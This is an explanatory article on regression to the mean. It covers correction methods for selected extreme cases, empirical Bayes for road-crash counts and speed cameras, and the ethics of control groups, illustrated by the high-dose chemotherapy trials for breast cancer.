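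With 500 high scorers instead of 50, the standard errors shrink to about 0.36 and 0.74, but the bias from a wrong ρ stays the same. The calculation is then more accurate than a randomised control group only if the assumed ρ is within about 0.03 of the true value. A clinic that assumed 0.7 would report an effect of −5.1 with a 95% confidence interval from −5.8 to −4.4, which excludes the true effect. With 50 patients, the interval would have run from about −7.3 to −2.8 and just included it.

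Measuring ρ precisely takes many untreated people. The clinic would need repeat tests from about 160 of them to get a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1, and from about 1,750 to get ±0.03.

Even a precise estimate of ρ can be wrong for this calculation if it comes from the wrong interval or group. Test manuals often report the correlation between scores a few weeks apart, which is usually higher than the correlation between scores a year apart. A clinic that used the short-term figure would underestimate the expected fall and credit the diet with the difference. Using the correlation among the dieters themselves, which is only about 0.27, would overestimate the fall. Step 3 would then give an expected fall of 15 points, and a diet that lowers scores by 3 points would appear to raise them by nearly 4.

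Evaluators who have no other source for ρ are often tempted to estimate it from the treated group. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* notes that researchers seldom publish all the necessary figures. It uses an imaginary trial of a cell therapy for 50 people with multiple sclerosis, all scoring at least 6 on a ten-point disability scale. Their average score falls by 0.50, enough to matter to patients. The tutorial estimates the standard deviation (3.0) and the correlation (ρ = 0.70) from the trial, using formulas that allow for the selection. It then calculates an expected fall of 0.59 and concludes that the therapy probably had no effect.

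The conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation is rough. The tutorial estimates C by dividing the share of patients who score exactly 6 by the share who score more. The usual normal-curve formula, applied to the 48% of patients who score 6 or above, gives an expected fall of about 0.75. Allowing for selection also doesn't remove the treatment's effect on ρ. If the therapy helped some patients much more than others, it would lower the correlation between their scores, which would raise the calculated fall and make the therapy's benefit look smaller than it was.

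### When the scores are skewed

The correction can be wrong even with the correct μ, σ and ρ if the scores aren't normally distributed. If Linden's 34 low-scoring controls had been through an ineffective coaching programme, the correction would have removed only 3.4 points of their 8.3-point rise, and an evaluator would have wrongly attributed the other 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7) to the programme.

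Part of the error arose because the formula estimated the group's starting average from the cutoff, giving 40.0 when the true figure was 36.7. An evaluator who used the true average would have predicted a rise of about 4.2, which is still only half the actual rise.

Linden's published figures are also not quite consistent with each other. If 34 of the 118 people averaged 36.7, the standard deviation for all 118 must have been at least 10.5, not the 8.3 he reports. But using 10.5 raises the formula's prediction only to 3.8, so the discrepancy doesn't explain the shortfall.

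Linden recommends putting a confidence interval around the calculated change. His ran from 1.5 to 5.2, and he points out that it overlaps the interval for the actual change, 4.4 to 12.2. The overlap is not very reassuring, because the actual change of 8.3 was well outside the calculated interval. That interval accounts for the small sample, but not for scores that don't follow the assumed normal curve. He also suggests transforming the scores to make them closer to normal, though the result may be hard to interpret. Counts, such as crashes at a junction, need a different model.

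Shrinkage can also go too far. Efron describes a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Each gene's score measured the difference between the two groups, with noise that had a standard deviation of 1. The James–Stein rule multiplied every score by 0.224, so a gene that scored 4 got an estimate of 0.90, compared with 2.56 from a more flexible method. Most of the genes probably had no connection with the disease and a few had a strong one, so a score of 4 was much less likely to be luck than the James–Stein rule implied.

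Extreme cases will therefore fall further than the normal formula predicts if luck produced the long tail of scores, and less if real differences produced it.

The flexible method uses Tweedie's formula. For a test whose noise has variance v, it is

estimated underlying value = Y + v × (slope of log f at Y)

where f is the distribution of everyone's observed scores. Where high scores are rare and getting rarer, the slope is negative and the estimate moves down. If f is normal, as at the clinic, the formula gives the same answer as step 3. It doesn't require the underlying values to be normal, but the noise must be, and it takes a lot of scores to estimate the slope in the thin tail where the selected cases are.

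An evaluator with good records may be able to measure the expected fall directly instead of using these formulas. The clinic could take the scores from the two years before the diet began, pick the top 50 patients in the first year and see how far their scores fell in the second. The result would already include the effect of any skew. This method still assumes that nothing else about the patients or the test has changed since.

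### Getting the slope from the treated group

The test by Mee and Chua needs μ but not ρ. It rests on the fact that a person whose baseline is exactly average has no expected fall. Without treatment, that person's follow-up should average μ. If it averages something else, Mee and Chua attribute the difference to the treatment. They fit this equation to the treated group:

follow-up = μ + τ + b × (baseline − μ) + error

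The slope b, estimated from the data, replaces ρ. The evaluator subtracts μ from every baseline, fits an ordinary regression line, and uses it to predict the follow-up for someone whose baseline equals μ. Subtracting μ from that prediction gives the effect τ, and a t-test checks whether τ differs from zero.

At the clinic, the fitted line should pass through 47 at a baseline of 50, giving an effect of −3. But the dieters all scored above 66 at baseline, so the evaluator has to extend the line about 20 points below their average, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error at 50. The standard error is about 6.4 points, nearly three times that of the randomised trial. The clinic would need around 370 dieters to match the precision of a trial with 50 people.

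The method also depends on the treatment changing everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose the diet instead removes 15% of each person's distance above the average. The 50 dieters would benefit by about 3 points, but a person with an average score would not benefit. The test would then estimate the effect as zero, even though the diet helped everyone who tried it.

Evaluators often don't know the population average, μ, either. *Regression toward the mean* proposes repeating the Mee–Chua test with different values of μ to see whether the conclusion changes. Its first example is eight students who failed a high-school test, took a refresher course and sat an equivalent test. Their average rose from 57.4 to 60.4. An ordinary before-after test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.043, which suggests the course worked. The Mee–Chua test gives 0.16 if μ is assumed to be 75, and no value of μ brings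 it below 0.05.

This doesn't mean regression to the mean caused the rise. The fitted slope for these eight students is 1.1, so the data show no sign of regression to the mean. With μ at 75, the estimated effect of the course is about 5 points, more than the raw rise of 3, but its standard error is 4.6, so eight students are too few to tell what caused the rise.

In another of its examples, 214 people with migraine had two years of homeopathic treatment, and their physical-health scores rose from 44.3 to 49.4. The rise was significantly larger than regression to the mean would predict for any population average below 55. The German average is about 50, and people with migraine are unlikely to be healthier than that, so regression to the mean can't explain the whole rise. This does not show that homeopathy works, because the patients may have recovered naturally or had other treatment, and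 the test doesn't separate those effects from the effect of homeopathy.

In the third example, ρ is missing as well. Three uncontrolled studies of bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, measured how far patients could walk in six minutes before and after treatment. None reported the correlation between the two distances. In the largest study, 99 patients improved from 322 to 364 metres. If the correlation was 0.2, the drug's benefit was significant only for a population average up to 347 metres. If it was 0.8, the limit was 448 metres. Readers who know neither the correlation nor the population average can't conclude much from the result, but they can see which values would make the benefit significant.

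When the evaluator knows the selection rule, likelihood methods that build the cutoff into the model are usually more powerful than Mee and Chua's approach. That approach is still useful for studies that report only averages and standard deviations, and Recchia maintains a free R package for it.

### Measuring more than once before treatment

In *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 methodological papers published since 2000. Of these, 32 dealt with regression to the mean. Eight proposed correction formulas and another eight used models of each person's path over several measurements. The reviewers found no single method that suits every study, but they found broad agreement across the papers that repeated measurements are valuable.

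One way to use them is to select people on the average of several baselines. Averaging m readings divides the noise variance by m, so a high average is less likely to be luck. For the top 5% at the clinic, the expected fall would be:

| Baseline readings averaged | Expected fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

The first extra reading removes nearly half of the expected fall, and each later one removes less. Averaging the readings also makes the calculation less sensitive to mistakes, because it leaves a smaller fall to correct for.

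Where the clinic can manage it, it is better to select patients on one reading and measure change from another. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends taking the second reading on a different occasion. The clinic would pick its 50 high scorers from the first test, then test all 50 again before the diet starts. The chance errors in the second test are independent of those in the first, so the group averages 62.4. If it averages 59.4 after the diet, the change is −3 and needs no correction for regression to the mean. The clinic doesn't need to know μ or ρ, and the standard error is about 1.3 points.

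The retest works only if the clinic keeps all 50 people, including those who score below the cutoff the second time, because dropping them would select on luck again. The second reading must also be far enough from the first for the luck to be new, since a patient who has had a stressful month may score high twice in one week. If half of the luck lasts until the retest but none lasts until follow-up, the 50 will average 66.5 on the second test and about 4 points of the expected fall will remain.

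A second baseline does nothing about trends or natural recovery, which would still count as part of the effect.

### Matching and adjusting without randomisation

Evaluators can also look for untreated people who resemble the treated ones. Suppose a second clinic in the same town tests the same kind of patients but doesn't offer the diet, and the evaluator finds 50 of its patients whose baseline scores match the dieters'. These patients were also picked for high scores, so their scores will also fall by about 8 points, and the difference between the groups at follow-up gives the diet's effect. Adjusting for baseline in a regression has the same purpose. Linden prefers matching in one respect, because it lets the evaluator check directly whether the two groups' baselines overlap.

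This works because both groups come from populations with the same average. If the averages differ, matching can create regression to the mean where there was none. Suppose clinic A serves an older town, where patients average 60 on the outcome measure, and gives all of them the diet. Clinic B's patients average 50 and get no diet. The diet has no effect, and ρ is 0.6 at both clinics. A year later, A's patients still average 60 and B's still average 50. An evaluator who subtracts B's change from A's, a method called difference-in-differences, correctly finds no effect.

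A more cautious evaluator worries that the two groups are so different and compares only patients with similar baselines, around 55. At clinic A, 55 is a low score, so those patients drift up to 57. At clinic B it's a high score, and they drift down to 53. The groups started level and ended 4 points apart, and the diet now appears to do harm. In general, the error is

(1 − ρ) × (average at A − average at B)

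Daw and Hatfield (2018) found the same pattern when they simulated programmes with no effect. When the treated and untreated groups differed in their usual level, matching on earlier outcomes biased a comparison that was otherwise unbiased. The bias was larger when the groups were further apart and when outcomes were less correlated over time. When the groups differed only in their trends, the comparison was biased even without matching, and matching did not add to the bias.

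Others had found matching helpful in simulations, and Garrido summarises the debate. Whether matching helps depends largely on why the groups differed at baseline. If the dieters scored higher because the clinic picked them for high scores, part of the gap is due to chance and will disappear anyway, which will look like an effect of the diet if the groups are unmatched. If they scored higher because they come from a less healthy population, the gap will persist, and matching will create a false effect.

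Statisticians know a version of this conflict as Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. In his example, a university wants to know whether its dining-hall food affects men and women differently. Neither group's average weight changes over the year. One statistician compares the average changes and finds no difference. Another adjusts for starting weight and finds that men gain more than women who started at the same weight. Both calculations are correct. A man and a woman of equal weight are probably a light man and a heavy woman, and each tends to move back toward the average for their own sex.

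Linden describes a correction for groups with lasting differences. Before adjusting, the evaluator shrinks each person's baseline score toward their own group's average. A patient's score of 55 becomes 57 at clinic A and 53 at clinic B, and the false effect disappears. The same correction would fail for the 50 high scorers because luck inflated their group average of 70.6, so shrinking toward it would leave the whole expected fall in the estimate. The evaluator therefore still has to know whether a gap between groups comes from a lasting difference or from luck.

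Older records can help show whether a gap between two groups is lasting. If clinic A's patients have averaged 10 points more than clinic B's for years, the gap is probably lasting, but if it appeared only at the test used for selection, much of it is probably luck. Checking the matched groups is less useful, because matching has already made them look alike. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) reports that testing whether matched groups had parallel trends before the programme doesn't reliably show whether the matching worked. It recommends publishing the matched and unmatched estimates side by side.

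Several of the papers that Bouka and colleagues reviewed advise against adjusting for a baseline taken after treatment began, since the treatment may already have changed it. Adjustment may be appropriate if treatment started after the baseline was taken, or if the baseline was used to decide who got treatment, as at the heart-risk clinic.

Researchers rarely explain which situation they think applies. Bouka and colleagues also examined 102 observational studies of changes in weight, blood pressure and similar measures. Half reported only results adjusted for baseline, 44% reported only unadjusted results and the rest reported both. Of the 57 that adjusted, 18 gave a reason, and only two of those gave regression to the mean as the reason. Many of the 102 studies followed general populations, not people picked for extreme readings, so the omission won't always have mattered.

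## Correcting counts at places picked for a bad record

Crash counts at a road junction are usually small, so the normal-curve formula doesn't suit them. Road safety researchers have their own version of the correction, and they have probably developed it further than anyone else who evaluates treatments without a randomised control group. A highway authority usually installs a speed camera or a new signal because a site's recent crash count was high, so regression to the mean affects almost every before-after comparison it makes. Few authorities will leave a known danger spot untreated for three years as a comparison, but they can use crash records from their other roads to predict how many crashes the bad sites would have had without treatment.

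*Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021) traces the method to a 1981 paper by English researchers. The engineer Ezra Hauer later refined the method, and *Before–After Evaluations* (Persaud, 2018) still describes it as the gold standard for road studies of this kind.

### A site's own count and the average for similar sites

Suppose an authority has 1,000 similar junctions and counts a year's crashes at each.

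| Crashes in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of junctions | 500 | 250 | 130 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

The authority treats the 50 junctions that had four or more crashes. Together they had 225 crashes, an average of 4.5 each, compared with 0.945 each for all 1,000 junctions. To judge the treatment, the authority needs to know how many crashes the 50 would have had the next year without it.

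Let λ be a junction's underlying rate, in crashes a year. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the junction's yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution whose mean and variance both equal λ. The authority can therefore work out from a single year's data how much of the variation is luck. The heart-risk clinic needed repeat tests, or some other measure of its test's noise, to find that out.

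If all 1,000 junctions had the same rate, the variance of their counts would be about 0.945, the same as the mean. It is actually 1.542. The extra 0.597 comes from real differences between junctions, which therefore account for about 39% of the variance. This share is the test-retest correlation ρ, and the prediction uses it in the same way as before:

expected count = w × (average for similar sites) + (1 − w) × (site's own count)

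where w = mean/variance = 0.945/1.542 = 0.613. For the treated junctions this gives 0.613 × 0.945 + 0.387 × 4.5, or about 2.32 crashes each. The authority should have expected the total to fall from 225 to about 116 if it had done nothing.

This is the gamma-Poisson form of empirical Bayes, and *Empirical Bayes Methods in Road Safety Research* (Vogelesang, 1997) sets out the theory. The weighted average is the best possible prediction if λ varies between sites according to a gamma distribution, which has a long tail on the right. The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution, so the authority can check the assumption against its own table. With this mean and variance, that distribution would give about 481 junctions with no crashes, 278 with one and three or four with seven or more. The table has 500, 250 and none, so the gamma curve fits roughly.

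### Robbins's identity

The statistician Herbert Robbins found that the expected number of crashes next year at sites that had at least *a* crashes this year equals the expected number this year at sites that had at least *a* + 1, whatever the distribution of underlying rates.

The proof takes a few lines. For a site with rate λ, the Poisson probability of exactly j crashes is

p(j) = e^(−λ) λ^j / j!

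Multiplying by j cancels one term of the factorial, which gives

j × p(j) = λ × p(j − 1)

When both sides are summed over every j from *a* + 1 upward, the left side becomes the number of crashes the site is expected to contribute this year to the total for sites with at least *a* + 1. The right side becomes λ times the probability that the site has at least *a* crashes, which is the number it is expected to contribute next year to the total for the selected group. The two sides are equal for every λ, so they are also equal for any mixture of sites.

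To use the identity, the authority adds up the crashes at junctions that had five or more. The total, 15 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 105, is the predicted number of crashes for all 50 treated junctions, or 2.1 each. The 30 junctions with exactly four crashes add nothing to this total, although they make up most of the group.

The same reasoning applies to sites with no recorded crashes. Favaro, Fortini and Jana (2026), in *Poisson empirical Bayes estimation of sums of random variables via minimum-distance methods*, restate Robbins's example: the best guess at how many accidents drivers with none this year will have in total next year is the number of drivers who had exactly one this year. By the same rule, the 500 junctions with no recorded crashes should have about 250 between them in the next period.

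Suppose the 50 treated junctions average 1.8 crashes in the following year. The estimated effect depends heavily on which prediction the authority compares that average with.

| Prediction without treatment | Crashes per junction | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Same as baseline | 4.5 | 60% |
| Gamma-Poisson | 2.32 | 22% |
| Robbins | 2.10 | 14% |

Most of the apparent benefit disappears whichever correction the authority uses.

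### Choosing between the two

Robbins's identity requires fewer assumptions but is less stable. For sites with exactly k crashes, it predicts an average crash count of (k + 1) times the number of sites with k + 1 crashes, divided by the number with k.

| Crashes this year | Robbins's prediction for next year | Gamma-Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.35 |
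| 3 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.90 |

Robbins's formula predicts no crashes next year at the five worst junctions, only because no junction had seven. It can give similarly absurd results with real data. *Empirical Bayes*, a textbook chapter by Efron and Hastie, uses the claims of 9,461 holders of car insurance. The formula predicts 6 claims next year for a customer who made five, but only 1.75 for one who made six. The gamma version predicts 1.34 and 1.57. For the 7,840 people with no claims, the two methods almost agree, at 0.168 and 0.164.

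Shen and Wu (2022), in *Empirical Bayes estimation*, show mathematically that rare high counts make Robbins's estimator less accurate than a method that first estimates the distribution of underlying rates by maximum likelihood. Like Robbins's estimator, that method doesn't need the gamma assumption. Favaro and colleagues develop related methods for predicting totals. These methods did about as well as the older ones on simulated and real data.

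Adding up everything above a cutoff, as the authority did, smooths out much of the instability. Vogelesang reports that when Hauer and Persaud compared the two corrections on road and driver records, the gamma-Poisson version was better for every count above one. Robbins's was slightly better for sites with zero or one crash.

### How close the predictions come

Hauer and Persaud also imagined a ministry that hires a shaman to pray for road sections with seven or more accidents in a year. As Vogelesang retells it, the prayers would appear to cut accidents by about 30%. The road sections were 142 real one-kilometre stretches of highway in Ontario, which had 1,264 accidents in one year and 907 in the next. Robbins's identity predicts 830 for the second year from the first year's counts alone, which is a little low but much closer than assuming the total would stay at 1,264.

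The corrected count for a small group of sites is still very uncertain. Hauer's example, again from Vogelesang, is seven road sections chosen for resurfacing because each had at least 15 accidents in three years. The counts were 15, 15, 16, 18, 18, 23 and 27, a total of 132. Under Robbins's identity, the prediction for the next three years is the total without the two 15s, which is 102, with a 90% interval from 66 to 138. If 110 accidents then happened, an evaluator who treated 132 as the expected number, with an interval of 114 to 150, would report a significant improvement, even though 110 is more than the corrected prediction. If 145 happened, the same evaluator would report no change and miss a significant deterioration.

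The junction example has the same weakness. Without treatment, the 95% range for the 50 junctions' crash total would be about 64 to 146 by Robbins's identity and about 89 to 143 by the gamma-Poisson method. The 90 crashes that followed treatment fall inside both ranges, so neither the 14% nor the 22% reduction is good evidence that the treatment worked.

A longer record reduces the expected fall. In the Hertfordshire data that Vogelesang describes, it was over 20% with one year of records, about 11% with two and about 8% with three. But in the resurfacing example the expected fall was 23% even with three years of records, because the sections came from the extreme end of a large network.

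### Speed cameras in Britain

In 2000 the British government let eight pilot areas pay for speed and red-light cameras out of the fines, and it later extended the scheme nationally. In June 2004 the transport secretary, Darling (2004), told Parliament that an independent review of the first three years had found that cameras cut deaths and serious injuries at their sites by 40%.

Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues then extended the analysis to four years and 38 areas in *The national safety camera programme*. At camera sites, 42% fewer people were killed or seriously injured, and there were 22% fewer injury collisions. The researchers conceded that both figures included some regression to the mean, according to Local Transport Today's *Cameras ‘do save lives’* (2010). They used empirical Bayes, but Transport Scotland says they applied it only to a subset of the data.

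Regression to the mean could produce the larger fall in deaths and serious injuries that many people would expect from slower traffic. Serious crashes are rarer than minor ones, so luck accounts for more of the variation in their numbers. If an authority picks sites because they had many serious crashes, serious crashes will fall further than all crashes, even if the cameras have no effect.

Later studies tried to correct for the expected fall. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) compared cameras with other ways of slowing traffic, and allowed for general trends, regression to the mean and crashes that move to nearby roads. On average, injury accidents fell by about one per kilometre per year, and the reduction was similar for every type of scheme.

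Other researchers avoid the correction by leaving out the selection period. They divide each site's history into the years before the selection period, the selection period, any gap before the camera went up, and the years with the camera. The years before selection and the gap can then serve as the baseline, like the clinic's second test before the diet. Transport Scotland would ideally use the three years after the decision to install a camera as the baseline, but says such a period is rarely available. Using the years before selection gives more data, but the evaluator then has to allow for how much safer or busier the roads have become since.

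Two analyses of this kind disagree. In a report for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, Richard Allsop of University College London found that fixed cameras reduce collisions even after allowing for trends and regression to the mean, according to TransportXtra's *Speed cameras do cut collisions, says academic’s new guide* (2013). Road Safety GB's headline gave the size of the reduction: *Deaths and serious injuries down a quarter near speed cameras*.

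Dave Finney, a critic of cameras, found no evidence that fixed cameras had reduced collisions in the Thames Valley, the only region his result covers. In reply, the cameras' former operations manager called the method badly flawed, as Forster (2014) reports in *Are the safety benefits of fixed speed cameras real, or imaginary?* But the transport department's head of statistics had called the basic framework that Allsop and Finney share "straightforward and logical", according to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*. The disagreement is therefore more likely to be about the data and how each analyst adjusted for trends than about whether to leave out the selection period.

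Together, these studies suggest that cameras prevent crashes, but fewer than the 42% figure implies. The difference between the 42% and Allsop's figure of a quarter is not a valid estimate of regression to the mean, because the two figures cover different sites and years.

The uncorrected comparison has persisted. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994) listed it as a common pitfall. Twenty years later, TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards* criticised London's transport authority and the Scottish and Welsh camera partnerships for misleading claims about the benefits of cameras. It also warned against using the period just before installation as the baseline.

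### Crashes that seem to move next door

Treating a site can also appear to make nearby roads more dangerous. Boyle and Wright found in 1984 that crashes in London rose by about 10% at sites bordering treated ones. They suggested that drivers became less careful after passing through the improved site. If so, counting crashes only at the treated sites would exaggerate the benefit to the whole network.

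Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. A site next to a danger spot tends to carry similar traffic, so its underlying rate is probably high too. But the authority didn't pick it, so its recent count was fairly low. On average, such a count is below the underlying rate by chance and should rise. Vogelesang describes an analysis of 10,011 accidents in the Lothian region of Scotland, in which this effect alone would have raised accidents at bordering sites by 10% and lowered them at treated sites by about 25%. Another researcher, Maher, simulated neighbouring sites with similar rates and no treatment, and still produced an apparent migration of more than 10%. Vogelesang concludes that regression to the mean accounts for most of the apparent migration. Some real migration is still possible. For instance, drivers may change their route to avoid a new stop sign and have accidents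 on the new route instead.

### What the correction takes for granted

The result depends on which sites count as similar. If the 50 treated junctions are busier than the rest and belong to a group that averages 1.5 crashes a year, the gamma-Poisson prediction rises from 2.32 to about 2.66 (keeping the same weights), and the estimated benefit rises from 22% to 32%. Engineers try to deal with this by replacing the simple average with a model that predicts crashes from traffic and road layout. Transport Scotland says analysts should develop this model independently of the sites under evaluation. Persaud thinks the choice of reference group still needs more research.

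Such models also go out of date, as Hirst (2003) warns. If roads have become safer since the model was built, it will overestimate how many crashes would have happened without treatment and make the treatment look more effective than it is.

Traffic can change at the treated sites alone. If 10% of drivers start avoiding a junction because of its new camera, and crashes fall in proportion, the authority should expect about 2.09 crashes there even if safety does not improve. The benefit for drivers who still use the junction is then about 14%. For this reason, Mountain and colleagues estimated the effects of speed and traffic volume separately.

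The evaluator also has to know when and how the authority chose its sites. Both corrections should use the counts that led to the choice. If the authority used the records for 2019 to 2021 and the evaluator takes 2020 to 2022 as the baseline, the 2022 count has no selection effect, and a full correction will be too large. Robbins's identity predicts the combined total for all sites above the cutoff. If engineers treated only some of those sites, perhaps because of a recent death or complaints from residents, the prediction may not apply to the ones they picked.

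### Why road engineers seldom toss a coin

A randomised control group would remove most of these worries. Vogelesang describes the ideal as finding two sites with similar records and tossing a coin to decide which to treat, but doubts that it would work. One objection is that no two sites are exactly alike, but randomisation doesn't require them to be. A more serious objection is that the counts are too small to give a significant result.

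If the authority had treated 25 of its 50 worst junctions and left the other 25 alone, and the treatment prevented 22% of crashes, a year's data would have had only about a one-in-five chance of giving a significant result. For an 80% chance, the authority would need about 165 junctions in each group. Only one junction in 20 qualifies, so its network would need about 6,600 junctions. Counting crashes for three years after treatment would roughly halve these numbers, but drivers at the untreated junctions would have to wait three years for the improvement.

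One British study used untreated control sites to test yellow bars painted across the approaches to roundabouts at shrinking intervals to make drivers slow down. Compared with the control sites, the bars reduced the relevant kinds of accident by 57%. Hauer and Persaud then ignored the control sites and applied Robbins's identity to the treated ones. They estimated reductions of 52% to 63%, depending on the cutoff, whereas the simple before-after comparison gave 64% to 76%.

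## When leaving extreme cases untreated is unacceptable

Road engineers mostly give practical reasons for not using randomised control groups. Doctors and teachers are more likely to say that leaving the worst cases untreated is wrong. Their argument has three premises:

1. Extreme cases have the most to lose if they go without treatment.
2. The treatment probably helps them.
3. It is wrong to withhold a treatment that probably helps people just to learn whether it works.

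Sometimes all three are true, and then nobody should put extreme cases in an untreated control group. But people often believe a treatment helps because they have seen extreme cases improve after it, and regression to the mean makes that evidence unreliable.

### What the worst cases stand to lose

The 50 high scorers at the heart-risk clinic are in more danger than other patients, but less than their baseline scores suggest. Only about 11 of them have an underlying score above the selection cutoff, so staff who rely on the baseline scores will overestimate the risk of making a patient wait a year for the diet.

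The patients in most danger have the most to gain from a treatment that works, but a bad treatment can also harm them the most. A useless diet wastes some effort, but a useless treatment with severe side effects can kill, and doctors tend to offer treatments with such side effects to the patients who are worst off.

### How likely the treatment is to help

A doctor who put all 50 patients on a worthless diet would see about 42 of them improve. She would sincerely believe the diet worked, and colleagues who tried it on their own high scorers would agree with her.

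Joffe and Truog's *Equipoise and Randomization* collects several reviews of how often new treatments beat standard ones in past trials. In adult cancer trials run by one publicly funded American group, 29% of results favoured the new treatment and 3% favoured the standard one. In published trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, 56% favoured the new treatment and 44% the standard one. A new treatment is therefore far from certain to be better, but preferring it can still be reasonable, since the new treatments in the American group's trials were on average 20% more effective against the cancer.

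### Whose uncertainty counts

Equipoise is real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Ethicists usually require it before researchers randomise people between the two, though they disagree about who has to be uncertain. They require it because then neither group gets a treatment that anyone has good reason to think is worse.

In 1974, Charles Fried argued that the individual doctor must be uncertain which treatment is better. Patients are entitled to their doctor's honest advice, so a doctor who prefers one treatment should say so, and shouldn't offer a trial if the patient can get that treatment elsewhere. Few trials could meet this standard. Most doctors have at least a hunch, and those who run a trial have often helped to develop the treatment. Even a neutral doctor will form a view as results come in.

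In 1987, Benjamin Freedman proposed a looser standard, clinical equipoise, under which a trial is acceptable as long as there is "an honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians about the preferred treatment". A doctor who prefers one treatment can still enrol patients, because medical knowledge belongs to the profession as a whole, not to individual doctors.

The two standards can conflict. In 2004, doctors at Boston Children's Hospital discussed a trial of how low a critically ill child's red-cell level should fall before a transfusion. They usually transfused at about 21%, although they had no data to support this and practice differed at other hospitals. A few argued that this disagreement among hospitals obliged them to support the trial. Most refused to enrol patients unless they, or at least their own group, were unsure which level was best.

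Regression to the mean makes a single doctor's experience misleading, which is a reason to prefer Freedman's standard. But it can mislead a whole profession in the same way. Robert Levine's version deals with this better because he asks whether there is a scientifically validated reason to expect one treatment to be superior. A consensus built on before-after comparisons would not be such a reason.

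Some critics think the patient's uncertainty matters most. Two breast cancer operations may give similar survival, for example, but a woman may still strongly prefer one. In 2003, Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected equipoise altogether. They argued that it wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research, which aims to produce knowledge. They would instead ask whether the question is worth answering, whether the trial can answer it, whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and society, and whether participants have given informed consent.

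On this view, an adult may accept a modest expected loss to help future patients, so the third premise is too strong. But seriously ill people usually come to a doctor expecting the best available care, and young children and unconscious patients can't consent. Joffe and Truog think nearly all clinical research involves some compromise between care and science. In their example, a chemotherapy study requires a white-cell count of 1,500 before each cycle, so a patient who arrives with 1,450 has to go home, even if her own doctor would have treated her.

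### What the Declaration of Helsinki allows

The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the profession's main statement on research ethics, doesn't use the word equipoise. Its general rule is that researchers must test a new intervention against the best proven one. It allows a placebo or no treatment in two situations:

- No proven intervention exists.
- There are compelling scientific reasons for using a placebo, no treatment or something other than the best proven intervention, and participants will not face additional risks of serious or irreversible harm as a result.

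The second exception will rarely apply to extreme cases, because they are usually at risk of serious harm. If proven drugs exist for the clinic's high scorers, both arms should get them, and the trial should test what the diet adds.

The Declaration does not define what counts as proven. If before-after results are enough, a popular but useless treatment could become the standard that every control patient must receive. However, the Declaration says that researchers should keep evaluating even well-proven interventions. It also says that doctors who use an unproven treatment outside a trial should avoid compromising clinical trials, and that researchers should then study the treatment.

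### Bone-marrow transplantation for breast cancer

In the 1980s, many cancer doctors thought much higher doses of chemotherapy might help women whose breast cancer had spread. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors collected some of the patient's marrow or stem cells before treatment and returned them afterwards.

*NCI's Initiatives to Save the Breast Cancer ABMT Trials* (Wade, 1996) reports that in early transplant studies, about one in five women survived for several years without the disease returning, which was better than earlier patients had done on ordinary treatment. But these studies had no control arms, and the women in them were carefully selected, while the records of ordinary treatment included women too old or too ill for a transplant.

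The women's better prospects came partly from how doctors had chosen them, but the doctors credited the transplant. Regression to the mean can lead to a similar mistake, though this was not regression in the strict sense, because nobody selected the women for an extreme score and then measured it again.

Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011) report in *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* that use of the treatment for breast cancer in North America rose sixfold between 1989 and 1995. Meanwhile, researchers had difficulty recruiting patients for the randomised trials. The US National Cancer Institute had been sponsoring large trials since 1991, but by October 1995 its trial for women with metastatic disease had enrolled only 305 of its target of 549 patients.

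It was hard to enrol breast cancer patients in trials of high-dose chemotherapy with a transplant, partly because people already believed in the treatment. Patients sued insurers who refused to pay for it, according to NEJM Clinician. Money was another obstacle. Wade describes women whose insurance would cover a transplant as ordinary care but not as part of a trial. Hospitals also earned more by giving every patient a transplant than by joining a trial in which only half would get one, and some offered patients their own studies without a control arm. The National Cancer Institute's *High-Dose Chemotherapy for Breast Cancer* (2001) reports that one of five trials the institute had marked as high priority closed without results because too few patients enrolled.

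The trial for metastatic disease eventually randomised 199 women whose cancer had responded to ordinary chemotherapy. After three years, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the control group were alive, a difference that was not significant. Infections, vomiting and other side effects were much more common in the transplant group.

Berry and colleagues later pooled six trials with 866 women. Median survival was 2.16 years with high-dose treatment and 2.02 without it, a difference of about seven weeks. The death rate was 13% lower in the high-dose group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 25% reduction to a 2% increase. The treatment did delay the cancer's progression, from a median of 8.3 months to 11.0. The charity Susan G. Komen's summary of another review also lists more treatment-related deaths in the high-dose group.

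The pooled trials rule out the large benefit that had made a control group seem cruel, though not a small one. Patients in the control groups gave up little, if any, benefit and avoided a gruelling treatment. Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* estimates that about 30,000 women had high-dose chemotherapy with a transplant before trials showed no benefit over standard chemotherapy.

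### When withholding treatment was wrong

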